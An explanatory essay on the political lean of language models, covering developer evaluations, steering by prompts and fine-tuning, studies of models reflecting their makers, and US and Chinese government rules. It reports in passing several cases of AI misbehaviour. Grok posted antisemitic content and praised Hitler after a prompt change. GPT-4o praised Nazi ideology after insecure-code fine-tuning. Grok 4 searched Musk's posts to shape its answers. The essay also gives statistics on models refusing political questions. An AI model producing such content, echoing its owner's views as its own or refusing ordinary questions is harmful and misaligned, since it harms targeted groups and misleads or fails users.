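In the Washington Post's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. That makes it look like a good candidate for a counterexample to the strict version of Hagendorff's claim, that a harmless and honest model must lean left.

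But a model can present both sides and still lean one way. Gemini gave about two one-sided answers, and those leaned left. A two-sided answer can also favour one side through its framing. Tam points out that a model explaining the abortion debate has to decide whether to begin with rights or with risks, and how much space to give each. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore has a judge compare each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing version and rate its slant from 1 to 5. A separate helpfulness score prevents a model from doing well just by being noncommittal.

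Gemini's 93% therefore doesn't refute Hagendorff by itself. The differences between models are a bigger problem for him. In the LessWrong rerun, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, far more of GPT-5.5's answers than of Claude Opus 4.8's were left of centre. Both companies train their models to be harmless and honest, so those aims leave a lot of room for other choices to affect a model's lean. Even Claude leans slightly left, which Hagendorff could count as support, but if any lean counts, however small, his claim is of little use for predicting how a model will answer.

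Hagendorff's argument makes a leftward tendency plausible where one party rejects well-supported facts, or where developers define harm in a way that liberals share and conservatives don't, but it doesn't establish that an aligned model must lean left. The strength of that tendency is unknown. To measure it, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same factual data, using a definition of harm written by liberals for one and by conservatives for the other. If both copies ended up equally far left, the claim that aligned models must lean left would be much harder to dismiss.

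## How far can developers choose a model's values?

Developers can influence a model's politics by changing its training text, its written principles, the instructions for raters, the fine-tuning examples or the system prompt. Changing the training text of a large model can cost millions of dollars, while rewriting a system prompt takes minutes.

### Training text and written principles

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the text available on the internet. A company that accepts this explanation could select different text, but it would have to pretrain a new model to find out whether that reduced the lean. Left-leaning pages may also contain useful information about medicine or law, so removing them could make the model worse at other tasks.

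Correcting the lean in post-training takes fewer resources. Developers can start by writing down how the model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises the relevant principle as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, "with the user in control". In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

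Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists more specific behaviours. Claude should use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The last rule still leaves a lot to the developer, who has to decide how much disagreement calls for several perspectives. Economists disagree, for example, about how many jobs a higher minimum wage destroys.

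Principles affect a model only if developers use them in training or in a prompt. In its "character training", Anthropic writes short descriptions of traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". If Claude writes two answers about gun control and only one reveals a political preference, the other should earn the higher reward. The process resembles RLHF, except that the reward depends on a written description instead of raters' preferences.

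Another of Claude's intended traits is respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024. This training weakens Hagendorff's argument that nothing in current alignment training offsets its emphasis on care and fairness, although Anthropic has not published how much this trait changes Claude's answers.

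Developers can also put their principles into the guidelines for raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote reference answers to political questions and used them to develop instructions for another language model that acted as the grader. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in most public comparisons take much the same position, so a developer who wants to change a model's politics may have to write new comparisons.

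### How companies score their own models

OpenAI's evaluation has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version claims that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more bias. It looks for five problems:

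- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. At worst, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. Bias appeared mainly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and liberal ones had the largest effect. This may be because a model that leans slightly left moves further from the middle when it echoes a liberal user and closer to it when it echoes a conservative.

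OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes, computer code and homework, show signs of political bias. If 1% of responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased.

Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from each political side, such as one for the Democratic case on health care and one for the Republican case. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

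In the results Anthropic published in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It found that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores, so GPT-5's result may understate how even-handed ChatGPT was for ordinary users.

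Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two agreed on 92% of individual judgements and differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such a response counts as bias.

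Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Anthropic found a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4, the highest of the six models it tested. The companies used different questions, so both figures could be correct, but neither is a neutral measurement, because every developer in this market benefits from looking fair. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

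A model can score high on Anthropic's test and still have a political lean. Most of the requests specify a side, so a model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still support the tax on a questionnaire. Grok 4 scored 96%, although Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were, on average, the most conservative of those they tested.

### Steering with prompts and partisan text

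A few sentences in a system prompt can change how political a model sounds. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt moved many models towards a more neutral stance that more users trusted, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropic includes its list of even-handed behaviours in the prompt for its Claude website, and reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but doesn't always work. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to use these instructions and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

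xAI's experience shows how hard it is to predict the effects of a prompt. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In early July, the published prompt told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network.

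xAI removed the line, but later blamed outdated code that had added other instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. If that account is right, Grok partly copied extremists because its instructions told it to sound like the people it was talking to. This is a simpler explanation than Krugman's claim about conspiracy theories.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effect doesn't depend on a particular prompt. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda collected right-wing posts from the social network Truth Social and left-wing ones from Reddit. They used a large Llama model to help select the text and turn it into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training small Llama and Mistral models on these pairs with direct preference optimization moved them left or right, as intended.

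This kind of steering needs little data or money. In 2023, Rozado used about 5,000 examples and less than $300 of computing to make a right-wing version of a GPT-3 model. A year later, he trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 on roughly 7 million tokens each, about a millionth of the 6 trillion that the Olmo 3 team aimed to use for pretraining. Stammbach and colleagues (2024) used about 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament to train a Llama 3 model that could express the views of different parties.

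But training may also have effects that developers didn't want, such as the hostility towards outsiders in Hu and colleagues' models or GPT-4o's praise for Nazi ideology after training on insecure code. Steering can also work better in one direction than the other, as Bhatia and colleagues found for immigration.

### Do models reflect their creators?

If developers can steer models this easily, models from different companies and countries should differ. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in how 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists and economists. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

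The researchers asked each model about a person in up to six languages, without mentioning politics. One request was just "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" (0) to "very positive" (1). Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral (0.5).

They also gave each person tags, such as "environmentalism" or "free market", and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. If a model's descriptions of two environmentalists were "positive" (0.75) and "very positive" (1), its average for that tag would be 0.875. Because some models describe almost everyone warmly, the researchers subtracted the overall averages, leaving only relative preferences.

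Western models were comparatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries were less so. Chinese models were particularly critical of people who oppose the Chinese government. The differences were largest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than the Chinese models did, while the Chinese models gave much higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

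Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and less favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model appeared more international in outlook than Baidu's, which is aimed at the domestic market.

These results are compatible with deliberate choice. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier when answering in French and Spanish. Baidu has commercial and legal reasons to please Chinese users and officials. But differences in data could produce a similar pattern without anyone choosing it. A Chinese company may use more Chinese text and hire Chinese contractors because both are easier to find. So even if a model's preference for its home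 country comes from post-training, as Bladon and Bent conclude it does, it could still be unintended.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they train their models. They think design choices matter as well as the language of the text, but they count choosing the training text as a design choice. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the ratings.

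The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini, while Meta's were closer to Gemini. This fits the paper's title poorly, because few people would say that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic share Musk's politics. The models also date from 2024, and xAI has publicly tried several times to change Grok since then. The study is therefore better evidence that a model's politics depend on its maker than that they match its owner's.

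### Why Grok and Arya still lean left

Grok and Arya are the clearest examples of models whose developers wanted something other than the usual left lean. Yet both gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in a 2026 Washington Post test. Small fine-tuning experiments show that a company could have produced the opposite result, which raises the question of why the developers of Grok and Arya did not.

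Musk has blamed the training text. In June 2025, he complained that models learn from too much "garbage" and announced a plan to have Grok rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correct it and use the result for retraining. If the text is the cause, a few instructions or example conversations may be too weak to counteract it. The earlier formula for preference training shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a model initially gives the left-leaning answer four times as often as the right-leaning one. If the reward model scores the right-leaning answer higher by g points, the odds become

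4 × e^(−βg).

With β = 1, the right-leaning answer needs a lead of 1.39 points to make the odds even and 2.77 points to reverse them to 1 to 4. If the lead is under 1.39 points, the model will still lean left, but less than before. An audit would make that look like a failure, even though the training had worked.

A company can also inherit another developer's choices. Small companies can rarely afford to pretrain a large model, so they usually adapt someone else's. If Gab did this, it had to override any conflicting values the original developer had taught the model. Grok could similarly pick up other chatbots' values from text they wrote, which is now common online.

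Krugman's point about facts can't explain answers about values. The 30-word limit in the Post's test may have contributed, as it did for other models, but nobody has tested Grok and Arya without the limit.

Developers seem to have more success with single issues. Musk is outspokenly conservative on transgender rights, and Grok took the right-leaning side on that issue in the Post's test. It was also more conservative than its rivals on gender in the Swedish study. xAI could have trained Grok on examples about gender without much changing its answers on taxes and health care. But Grok also learns from posts on X, where Musk and people who agree with him are prominent, so its agreement with Musk doesn't prove that xAI intended it.

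A model can also pick up its owner's views by searching for them. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that Grok had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then instructed Grok in its system prompt to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

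### Government pressure

Governments can also influence which values developers choose. The US government does this mainly through what it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate information and acknowledging uncertainty, and they must show "ideological neutrality", which means not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

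The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public. It also lets developers build in political judgements if users ask for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the second condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

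The procurement rules followed in December 2025, when *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluations, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters and tests with politically opposed prompts, which are much like Anthropic's tests. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

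Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires vendors to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. It excludes contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities because the department is still working out how to apply the rules to research. The Pentagon issued its guidance in October (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). Contractors get 15 business days to respond when officials notify them of an output that may break the rules (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

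The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened its standard contract clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026. It removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term it does not define.

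In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) interviewed some of the people who had commented on earlier drafts of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the company behind it.

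There is no good evidence yet of how much these rules have changed models. A company could give federal customers a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot alone. But maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two, and vendors facing a vague rule with a costly penalty have a reason to avoid anything an official might object to.

Chinese rules go further because they cover services for the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that could undermine the state or national unity. A 2024 technical standard turned these requirements into tests. Providers need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

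The standard also requires that a model refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore can't comply by making a chatbot refuse all political questions, and has to train it to give acceptable answers. A national version of the standard took effect in November 2025. These rules add to the influence of state media in the training text, which makes it harder to tell how much of a Chinese model's behaviour comes from each.

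### Can a model be neutral?

American officials, OpenAI and Anthropic all want models to be neutral, objective or even-handed. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Even a balanced model must emphasise some things over others, and people from different cultures would emphasise different things.

*It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (Social Science Space, 2025) argues that the American order shows ideology-free AI to be a fantasy, because it demands unbiased models while dictating how they discuss diversity policy. The order's two principles can also conflict. If the evidence on a disputed question strongly supports one party, an accurate answer will favour that party, and officials who think the question is ideological may call the answer biased.

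Defenders of neutrality can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Few teachers could explain the abortion debate with no slant, but their pupils can usually tell a fair summary from a one-sided one. Nobody has to locate the political centre to use Anthropic's paired requests, because people who disagree about health care can still agree that a model wrote a careful essay for one party and a careless one for the other. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time, which suggests that they share a rough idea of even-handedness.

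This reply works best when there are two established sides. Someone still has to choose the pairs, and a test built around Democrats and Republicans leaves out positions that are common elsewhere. Anthropic concedes that its evaluation focuses on the United States and that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Equal treatment is also a poor rule when the evidence strongly favors one side, as it does on evolution and vaccines.

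Even-handedness is therefore a coherent goal once a developer has specified the questions, the sides and the role of evidence. Calling a model even-handed is a weaker claim than calling it neutral, because people can reasonably reject those specifications. Publishing them at least lets users see what the developer chose.

Buyl and colleagues would rather have governments require this kind of openness than enforce neutrality, because they think politicians could easily abuse the power to enforce it. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open competition between opposing views. De Bie compares models to newspapers. Liberal democracies protect press freedom rather than requiring every paper to be neutral, and he suggests that AI rules should similarly protect freedom while preventing monopolies.

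The comparison with newspapers works only if people can choose between models with different politics. Readers in many countries can pick a left-wing or a right-wing paper, but the 19 leading models in Barmettler's study agreed with each other on Swiss policy more than politicians from the same party did.
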